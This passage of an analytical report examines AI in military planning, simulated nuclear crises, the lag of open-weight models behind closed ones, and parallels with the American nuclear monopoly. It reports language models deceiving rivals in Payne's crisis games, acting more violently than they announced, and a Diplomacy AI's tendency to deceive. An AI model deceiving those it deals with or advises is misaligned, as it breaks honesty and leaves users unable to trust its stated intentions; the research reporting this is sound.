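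The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, not the average. The company behind the tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them. Part of the score is therefore due to this preparation, and an army that bought the same model without it should expect a worse result.

The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Because the earlier tools had made mistakes involving weather, the third trial may have left out some of the problems that AI handles badly.

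Finally, the published scores show how many plans were workable but not how many would have beaten an enemy who was trying to guess them. Ohlund said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which models they used or how much newer ones have improved on them. It planned three more trials for 2026, starting in May, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

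### Faster work in exercises and operations

Other American services have made similar claims about speed. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental planner that soldiers used at a large exercise in California in July 2026. Officers can tell it what they want by drawing on a shared map. The Army says it could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, which is the programme's aim rather than a measured result.

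The wargame in March was the first use of WarMatrix, an AI system that connects the Air Force's existing models and data. The Air Force had been looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a staff could simulate a week of fighting in about a minute, then repeat it with different assumptions to learn which ones determine the outcome. The extra runs would not correct a wrong assumption about, for example, the enemy's morale.

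Faster planning can let a force move first, but it improves the plan itself only if the staff uses the time saved to check it.

There is less evidence from real operations. Park and colleagues cite reports that the US military has connected Claude to the Maven Smart System, its platform for analysing intelligence, where the model helps to sort information and prioritise possible targets. This account is second-hand and includes no measure of how well the model performs these tasks. Emil Michael described AI's role in timing strikes on the record, but he is also responsible for promoting the technology.

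Even a confirmed success with AI would be weak evidence that it improves planning, because American forces have won many short operations without it. Researchers would need to compare the operation with similar ones planned without AI.

A tournament announced in October 2026 may provide a better comparison. Marines and other service members will play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*). If the AI beats trained officers, it can plan well enough to be a useful adviser. But the tournament would not measure how much its advice improves an officer's performance.

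### AI leaders in simulated nuclear crises

Strategy is harder to test than airstrikes, because no panel of officers can say which strategy was valid. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London instead judged strategies by the outcomes of games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

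On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and informed only the side whose action it had replaced.

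The results of the games between different models were as follows.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 was the best adviser in crisis games with a deadline, where it escalated late and usually won. When time was unlimited, it was passive and lost every game, even though it had the larger nuclear arsenal. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The number of games was also very small.

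A government that bought the strongest model would not necessarily have the strongest strategist. But the tournament can't show whether any of these models would help a human leader, because AI played both sides in every game. All three are also older models now, and newer ones might play quite differently. Anthropic alone has since released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.2.

Payne also measured how well the models forecast their rivals' moves, which is what a commander would want most. He scored each action by severity, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the rival's actual move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 usually expected its rivals to be milder than they were.

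The average does not show the failures that decided games. In one crisis with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A forecaster who is usually right but misses a decisive move can be worse than none if the user has come to rely on the forecasts and stopped preparing for surprises.

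### Why the models escalate

Much of the attention to such experiments has focused on how violently the models play. In Payne's tournament, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse.

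None of the models ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side reduced its violence only a quarter of the time, so a leader who followed this kind of advice would have taken enormous risks for nuclear threats that mostly failed.

AI's tendency to escalate is not fixed. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) considerably reduced escalation with two changes that need no technical training. They partly repeated an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models led eight nations through 14 days of crisis. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

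The first change lowered the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The second added a short instruction that made the model think privately about its plan before acting.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
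| Think about how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction about de-escalation also ended the use of nuclear weapons in these games. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference, with a reduction of 8 per cent. Making the model apply an idea apparently helped more than giving it information.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. They tested one small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, ten times per setting. They chose it because its makers had given it little safety training, which should have made it harder to restrain, but a larger model may respond differently. They also did not measure whether a nation achieved its aims. A nation that avoided war by giving up everything it wanted would have scored well, so a lower score does not necessarily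 mean a better plan.

League and Dawson found another cause of escalation. In their game, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the AI players set their own agendas, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear war followed. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could write any move they liked, while Payne's chose from a list, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

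If the objective causes escalation, military users have a particular problem. Planning under US doctrine starts from the ends a commander has to reach, so a staff would almost always give its AI an objective like Red's. The staff would have to state the limits just as clearly, such as which losses are unacceptable and when a compromise is good enough.

People also escalate, so a fair test would compare them with AI in the same crisis. Payne cites one such comparison, by Lamparth and colleagues in 2024. In a crisis scenario between the United States and China, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and small changes in how the scenario was described strongly affected the models' behavior. The models tested are now several generations old.

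### Bargaining and political strategy

Political planning mostly means dealing with people who are partly partners and partly rivals. The board game Diplomacy roughly imitates this, because players must form alliances and usually end up betraying them. Payne cites work from 2021 in which AI reached superhuman performance in versions of the game without communication. A year later, an AI that could talk to other players negotiated impressively but also showed a worrying tendency to deceive. A foreign ministry could learn something from such a system, but a coalition government lacks the game's fixed rules and clear winner.

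The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simpler and allows far more games. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros studied almost 32,000 decisions by language models in tournaments of this game. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, with disastrous results against hostile opponents. Claude adapted more flexibly.

A party leader might ask an AI how to handle a coalition partner who has broken a promise. One model may tend to recommend forgiveness and another retaliation, whatever the partner is like. The leader would think she was getting an analysis of her situation, but part of the answer would depend on which model she had bought. If both parties used the same model, they might overlook the same things.

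Some evidence suggests that models have become better at telling opponents apart. Lamparth and colleagues found that models in 2024 could not represent meaningful differences between the people they dealt with. In Payne's games two years later, the models wrote distinct and mostly accurate descriptions of their rivals. Part of the difference may come from how the experiments were designed, because Payne's models could observe the same rival for up to 40 turns and had to assess it each turn. A politician's AI adviser would need similar records of how a colleague had behaved.

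### Cyber operations

AI may affect hacking earlier than other kinds of conflict, because a program can check immediately whether an attack worked, and developers can train models on the result. The break-ins by AI companies' own agents in 2026 show that current models can carry out real intrusions.

It is less clear whether this gives the attacker a lasting advantage. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI would change each of them. He expects AI to strengthen some and weaken others, and found no single answer for the field as a whole. He calls these conclusions preliminary, and they rest on reasoning rather than tests.

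### How a planning AI can harm its user

The errors in the second Air Force trial are more dangerous than absurd ones. Any officer would notice a plan that sent tanks to intercept aircraft, but it takes an expert to notice that a sensor will not work in fog. League and Dawson add that language models are especially likely to invent facts in long games. An army that replaces experienced planners with AI may lose the people who could have caught its mistakes. One lieutenant in the third trial seems to have used the tools sensibly. She described some of the plans as "80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point for her own.

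Predictable advice can hurt a user even when each recommendation is sound. At a low temperature, Elbaum and Panter's model was less violent, but its behaviour was also more uniform. If the commander's system runs at a temperature near zero, it will recommend the same bridge every time it receives the same facts, so a defender with a copy can predict its advice more easily. Raising the temperature would make the advice harder to guess, but in those experiments a higher temperature also made the model more aggressive. The commander might do better to ask the system for two good plans and choose between them herself by tossing a coin.

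An opponent can also exploit what the AI has learned about it. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint against Gemini. On turn 18 it announced an escalation but did very little. Gemini had noticed the pattern of empty threats, and on the final turn it predicted a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out nuclear war.

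Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this deception or merely changed its behaviour because time was running out. The result was the same for the side that relied on the forecast. A human enemy who knew that an army used AI forecasts could deliberately mislead them, for example by moving troops towards one bridge every week and withdrawing them until the software learned to ignore the movement.

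Claude's deception in the same tournament was more systematic. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once the crisis became serious, it usually did something more violent than it had announced. The other models had the record of earlier turns but failed to adjust. Having similar AI may therefore not be enough for either side to detect the other's deception.

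### The size of the advantage

The best-supported gain is in drafting options quickly, and its value depends on how well the staff can judge the drafts. Suppose a staff writes three plans, each with an independent 48 per cent chance of being valid. At least one will be valid about 86 per cent of the time. If an AI tool instead writes ten plans, each with a 97 per cent chance of being valid, at least one is almost certain to be valid. AI then raises the chance of using a valid plan by about 14 percentage points if the officers can recognise one, and by 49 points if they can't and choose at random.

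Judging by these figures, AI helps weak staffs most, but they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong. An experienced staff working on a familiar problem would make better plans without AI, so it would gain less from using it.

Drafting courses of action is also a small part of planning. In the framework behind the Air Force's trials, it is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take about four hours, and cutting the drafting step to one minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. The Air Force hopes AI will shorten the other 12 steps as well, which would save much more.

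This evidence supports a modest advantage across a whole operation. In the contest success function, it fits a 10 per cent rise in effective strength better than a doubling. This estimate is a judgement, because no trial here connects better drafting with victory. Newer models may also do better than those tested. For strategy and politics, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The same model won every crisis of one kind but lost most of another kind, and no humans played for comparison.

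The part of the advantage that depends on exclusive access is probably smaller still. Several companies built useful tools for the second trial in two weeks, so a capable rival could presumably build something similar. In the third trial, careful data preparation accounted for at least part of the best tool's performance. A rival can buy a comparable model, but to match that performance it would also have to prepare data on its own forces, weapons and maps.

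## How long a lead over rivals lasts

A rival that lacks a good planning AI can build one or download one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it. Once such a model matches the best closed one, even a state with no AI industry can have the same capability. Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models.

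### Estimates from 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

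How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. For hacking, the main source is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

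On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in one set of programming tests. American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models hijacked the target program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated network attack, the American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, although it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

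*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimates, for 3 December, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. About six months earlier, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) had extended a straight line through past lags and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December, though Doubleword warned that the line relied on a single benchmark.

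The lag may now be growing. In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because Chinese companies were finding it harder to rent advanced chips abroad and copy American models. It gives no calculation for this forecast.

### How researchers calculate the lag

The usual method looks back from the day a follower releases its model. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes it as:

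lag = D − T

The lag at the release of a new open-weight model is the number of days since any closed model first had an equal or higher score. Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model appeared over the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

The lag depends on which date counts as the release. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. Counted from that day, the lag was 52 days.

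A lag calculated this way measures how long a rival took to match an old model. A government with exclusive access wants to know how long its present model will stay unmatched, and that period may be longer. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a follower 8 points behind needs almost seven months to reach the leader's present level, even though its measured lag is four months.

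The two figures can differ because closed models improve in jumps. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, but the formula does not count that 9-point gap. AISI similarly warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

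### Why the figures can mislead

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. On CAISI's scale, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. The gap was much larger on some tests than on others.

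| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

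The maths tests can't show which of the two models is better because both get nearly everything right. RedMonk (2026) describes the same problem with an older test of school maths, which stopped being useful once open and closed models had both effectively solved it. A government that relied on such tests might mistakenly think its lead had vanished.

DeepSeek's model did much worse on the non-public tests. Its developers may have tuned it to the public ones, or the public questions may have got into its training data. DeepSeek may also have reported only the tests that suited its model. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. But its choice of subjects affects its result, because it gives hacking as much weight as mathematics.

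Changing the tests can also change a model's ranking. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index in October. By late November it was behind OpenAI's models. Artificial Analysis had changed its methodology in the meantime, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

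Even an accurate score may not reflect how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many real programming jobs. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, which hardly suggests such a difference in usefulness. None of these tests measures military planning either.

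Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after the release, the company's staff has had a seven-month lead. China has unpublished models too. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the true gap might therefore be smaller or larger than the public one.

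### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn from published research, and even when a developer keeps its method secret, they can learn from its success that the result is possible. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish its method, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, the first highly capable open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek described its method, so later developers did not have to rediscover it.

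Some followers do well because they are good at research. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives this as the simplest explanation for Zhipu's success. Zhipu was founded in 2019, and the first GLM language model dates from 2021.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some Chinese companies have heads of research or business who returned from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study in which 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 still worked at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. Staff movement probably spreads knowledge slowly on average, although one person who knows why an approach failed could save a rival months.

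A rival could end a lead at once by stealing a model's parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which would take up about three terabytes at one byte each and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A rival that stole a closed model of that size would get all its abilities and could remove its safeguards, but would still need enough chips to run it and would not learn how to build its successor. If an intelligence service stole a model and used it secretly, published estimates of the lag between rivals would not reflect it.

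### What distillation can and cannot copy

A rival can distil a model without breaking into any computer systems, by asking the stronger model (the teacher) many questions and training its own (the student) on the answers. Training the original model is expensive partly because developers have to process enormous amounts of data and run many experiments to find out what works. The teacher's answers let the rival skip some of this, because they are ready-made examples of good work.

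Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that trained a capable student model for $600, compared with $82,000 for Meta's Llama model. The comparison understates the cost of distillation, because the Stanford team started with Llama and the $600 covered only further training on answers from an OpenAI model.

In distillation, the student model learns mainly from the teacher model's answers. If safeguards block answers about breaking into software, the rival cannot collect them. This could be why Kimi K3 did much better at ordinary programming than at hacking, a weakness that The Decoder suggests distillation may explain. Developers can also leave out a skill deliberately. According to Inc. Russia, Moonshot says it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for the open version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

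Distillation does not give the rival the teacher model's private data, its developer's chips or the research skill needed to build the next model. A rival that relied on distillation alone would always be behind, because it could start copying each model only after gaining access to it.

Elbaum thinks distillation explains much of China's progress. By his figures, the United States controls about three quarters of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China 15 per cent. He argues that this leaves Chinese companies with too little computing power for the trial and error needed to discover frontier abilities from scratch. He concedes that distillation's contribution would be hard to measure.

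More efficient training could also be part of the explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. Either distillation or better training methods could produce that result.

Elbaum reports that Anthropic accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send millions of requests to its Claude models. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, warned in a memo that this kind of access was an "unprotected pipeline" for American intellectual property. Inc. Russia reports that after the release of Kimi K3, the White House accused Moonshot of training on an Anthropic model's answers and using banned Nvidia chips.

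Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. If Anthropic's figures are right, they show a large attempt to copy Claude, but they do not measure how much it improved the Chinese models.

Elbaum expects distillation to keep closing the gap as long as American companies release their models without restriction. But these companies release new models every four to six months, and he argues that if the US military got early access to them, the United States would already be launching the next model by the time a rival had copied and deployed the last. Each new model would renew the lead, so it would last unless the rival started to improve faster.

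### What could widen a lead

More computing power lets a developer run more experiments and train larger models. China is behind in both the number and quality of its chips. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin at up to 50 quadrillion. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. The lead could grow if American export controls keep limiting access to these chips, but Kimi K2.5 suggests that a follower can come close with far less computing power than the leader used.

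AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect. Amodei says this has been happening since about the summer of 2026, but public test scores offer little support so far. Epoch AI describes progress since September 2024 as linear. Amodei could still be right, because a two-year trend would hardly show a change that began in the summer, and Epoch's index leaves out unreleased models.

Suppose state A is four months ahead of state B and both improve by 14 points a year, so the gap is 4.7 points. A's AI then starts doing research, and A's pace doubles to 28 points a year. If B's AI can do the same once it reaches that level, B's pace doubles four months later. A is then still four months ahead, but the gap has grown to 9.3 points.

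If B lacks the chips to run the extra experiments, it may keep improving at 14 points a year. After a year at that rate, B would be eight months and almost 19 points behind. Automated research would then have both lengthened A's lead and made each month of it more valuable.

### Four months against the time needed to field a system

A country's armed forces cannot benefit from a lead until they have put the new model into service. The Pentagon took nearly seven months to do this with ChatGPT, and only for unclassified work. If a country is four months ahead of its rival and takes seven months to put its model into service, the rival's developers will have had an equally good model for three months by the time the leading country's officers start using theirs.

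The gap between the systems that officers on each side are using is:

gap = pace of progress × (lead + B's fielding time − A's fielding time)

The table shows this gap, in points on Epoch AI's index, for a four-month lead. Epoch AI puts the pace of progress at 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length and 14 for the frontier. The pace of 28 is hypothetical and doubles the frontier figure. A negative number means B's officers have the better system.

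| Pace | Both field equally fast | B fields three months faster | B fields six months faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 14 points a year | 4.7 | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| 28 points a year | 9.3 | 2.3 | −4.7 |

If A and B take equally long to field new models, A's four-month lead gives it more than four times as large an advantage at the fastest pace of progress as at the slowest. But if B fields new models six months faster than A, A's officers have the worse system at every pace, and the gap is larger when progress is faster.

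The formula assumes that both armies install new models continuously. If A instead replaces its model once a year and B every two months, the wait between replacements adds an average of about six months to the age of A's model and about one month to the age of B's. That five-month difference is enough to cancel a four-month lead, even if both sides take equally long to field each model.

A small office that can use a new model on the day it arrives avoids most of these delays, so an intelligence service's hacking team might get the full four-month lead. In July 2026, a team with the best American models and no safeguards could have used an AI that hijacked about half of the test targets, while a rival with Kimi K3 had one that hijacked none.

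## Whether a temporary lead can be turned into lasting power

A lead that ends within months matters in the long run only if the leader can use it to gain something rivals cannot later take away. The best historical test is the American nuclear monopoly. It lasted from August 1945 to August 1949, much longer than most estimates of the lead American AI developers have today.

### What the United States gained from its monopoly

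Before Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson believed the bomb would be a "master card" in settling the great issues of the postwar world, according to Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020). Secretary of State James Byrnes tried to use it this way in September 1945, when the Allied foreign ministers met in London. He told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling went on. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* recounts that Molotov replied with jokes of his own to show that the threat would win no concessions. The meeting ended without an agreement, and over the next three years communists allied with Moscow took full control of most of eastern Europe.

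Stimson changed his mind soon after Hiroshima. With Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, he tried to place all future atomic weapons under international control. According to Omnilogy, the Soviet Union might well have agreed to their approach. But Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb project, so he might have refused. He rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which the United States would have given up its bombs only after international inspections had begun.

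In June 1948, Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, but none of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin kept up the blockade for almost eleven months and lifted it only after an airlift had shown that the Western powers could supply the city.

The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious. His forces did not shoot down the aircraft in the Berlin airlift. In August 1945, he had dropped a plan to occupy part of Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, after President Truman objected. Hiroshima and Nagasaki may have intimidated him, according to an essay from the Wilson Center. But Truman had just accepted his claim to the nearby Kuril Islands, so Stalin had another reason not to quarrel. The bomb may have helped to deter Soviet attacks,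 but there is little sign that it made the Soviet Union give up anything it already held.

### Why the United States did not attack first

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In *A Wasting Asset* (1989), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that preventive war had considerable support in the early nuclear age, especially in the Air Force.

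One obstacle was the small number of bombs. The United States had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in parts, and a trained team needed about two days to assemble one. In April 1947, officials told Truman that no bomb was ready for use. The Army Air Forces had concluded in a 1945 study that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs, according to the military news site Sandboxx.

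The Air Force also had trouble reaching its targets. American bombers could strike Moscow only from foreign airfields, such as those in Britain, until the long-range B-36 entered service in June 1948. The B-36 was so unreliable that the Air Force did not consider it fully operational until 1951.

In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself bring surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper, raised a moral objection, arguing that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman publicly rejected preventive war the same year.

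### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Political scientists still disagree about whether a nuclear advantage helps a state get its way without fighting. They distinguish deterrence, which uses threats to stop an opponent from acting, from compellence, which uses threats to make an opponent do something or give something up, as Byrnes was trying to do.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), studied more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute this to the weapons' limited uses. A state gains little by destroying a province it wants, and it would face a severe political backlash for using nuclear weapons over anything less than survival. Its opponent therefore has reason to doubt the threat.

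Matthew Kroenig argues the opposite in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). In a crisis, he says, each side raises the risk of war until one backs down. The side with more nuclear weapons would suffer less if war came, so it can take more risk. In 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its goals.

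The two findings conflict less directly than the papers' titles suggest. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, and many of the targets in their data had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig also counts successful defence of the status quo, and he leaves out opponents without nuclear weapons, so his results do not directly test the effect of a monopoly. Both samples are small, and states choose which crises to enter. A state with a larger arsenal may win because it has stronger conventional forces, or because it avoids disputes it expects to lose.

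Sechser and Fuhrmann's work is more relevant to a state with exclusive access to a planning AI. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but its leaders could see that the United States was unlikely to use one in the dispute over Berlin. If an AI system found weaknesses in a rival's defences, the rival would likewise doubt that the state would exploit them if doing so meant starting a major war.

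### How the monopoly ended

In a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin describes how Americans tried to predict when their lead in atomic weapons would end. Their forecasts ranged from two years to never. They had only two cases to reason from: the United States, which had built an atomic bomb in three and a half years, and Germany, which had never built one.

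Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build a bomb depended on what the forecaster assumed. Groves was an engineer and thought the work extremely hard, so he settled on 20 years. Physicists who knew their Soviet colleagues' abilities tended to say about five. The forecasters didn't know when the Soviet project had begun or how much its spies had learned. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, and for two years no central intelligence agency. By 1949, the usual estimate was a further five to ten years, a compromise that nobody could justify, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

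Governments had to estimate how long the American monopoly on atomic bombs would last. The United States could rely on the bombs if it had 20 years, but might need a much more expensive conventional army if it had only five. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* calls these forecasts a crucial driver of policy.

Groves was optimistic partly because he had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium deposits during the war. Gordin confirms that uranium was the bottleneck in the Soviet project, so this control probably caused some delay. But people had barely looked for uranium before 1939, and the known deposits turned out to be a poor guide to how much existed. American officials who expect chip export controls to preserve a lead in AI could make a similar mistake if China finds another way to get computing power or needs less of it than they assume.

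AI developers learn from rivals in much the same ways as Soviet scientists learned about the American atomic bomb. The bombing of Hiroshima showed the Soviet scientists the most important fact, that a bomb was possible. The American government also published an official history of its project in August 1945, which left out classified details but described how the work was organised. Spies supplied about 1,000 more pages. Their most valuable information was that a plutonium bomb needed a design called implosion, but they gave only the basic idea, and the Soviet scientists had to work out the details.

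### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI may speed up AI research, so a monopoly on it could strengthen itself in a way that the nuclear monopoly did not, since a nuclear weapon does not help to design the next one.

A planning AI also has many uses short of war. A government could consult one about every clause of a treaty without threatening anyone, and its opponent might never know. Truman had no similarly limited way to use the atomic bomb in the negotiations in London. The difficulty of making credible threats therefore limits the everyday use of a planning AI less than it limits nuclear coercion.

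Other differences make an AI lead harder to exploit than the American nuclear monopoly. A rival that steals a model's parameters has a working copy, whereas Soviet spies obtained only information and their country still had to build the factories. A country with the best AI in 2026 also faces rivals that already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the American monopoly.

### What AI would have to do to disarm a nuclear power

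In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not change this. A state has survivable nuclear forces if enough weapons would remain after a surprise attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. Weapons can survive on submarines hidden at sea, on mobile launchers that move by road, or on bombers kept in the air. Superiority on the battlefield does not protect the attacker's cities, because the defender can hit them without first defeating the attacker's army.

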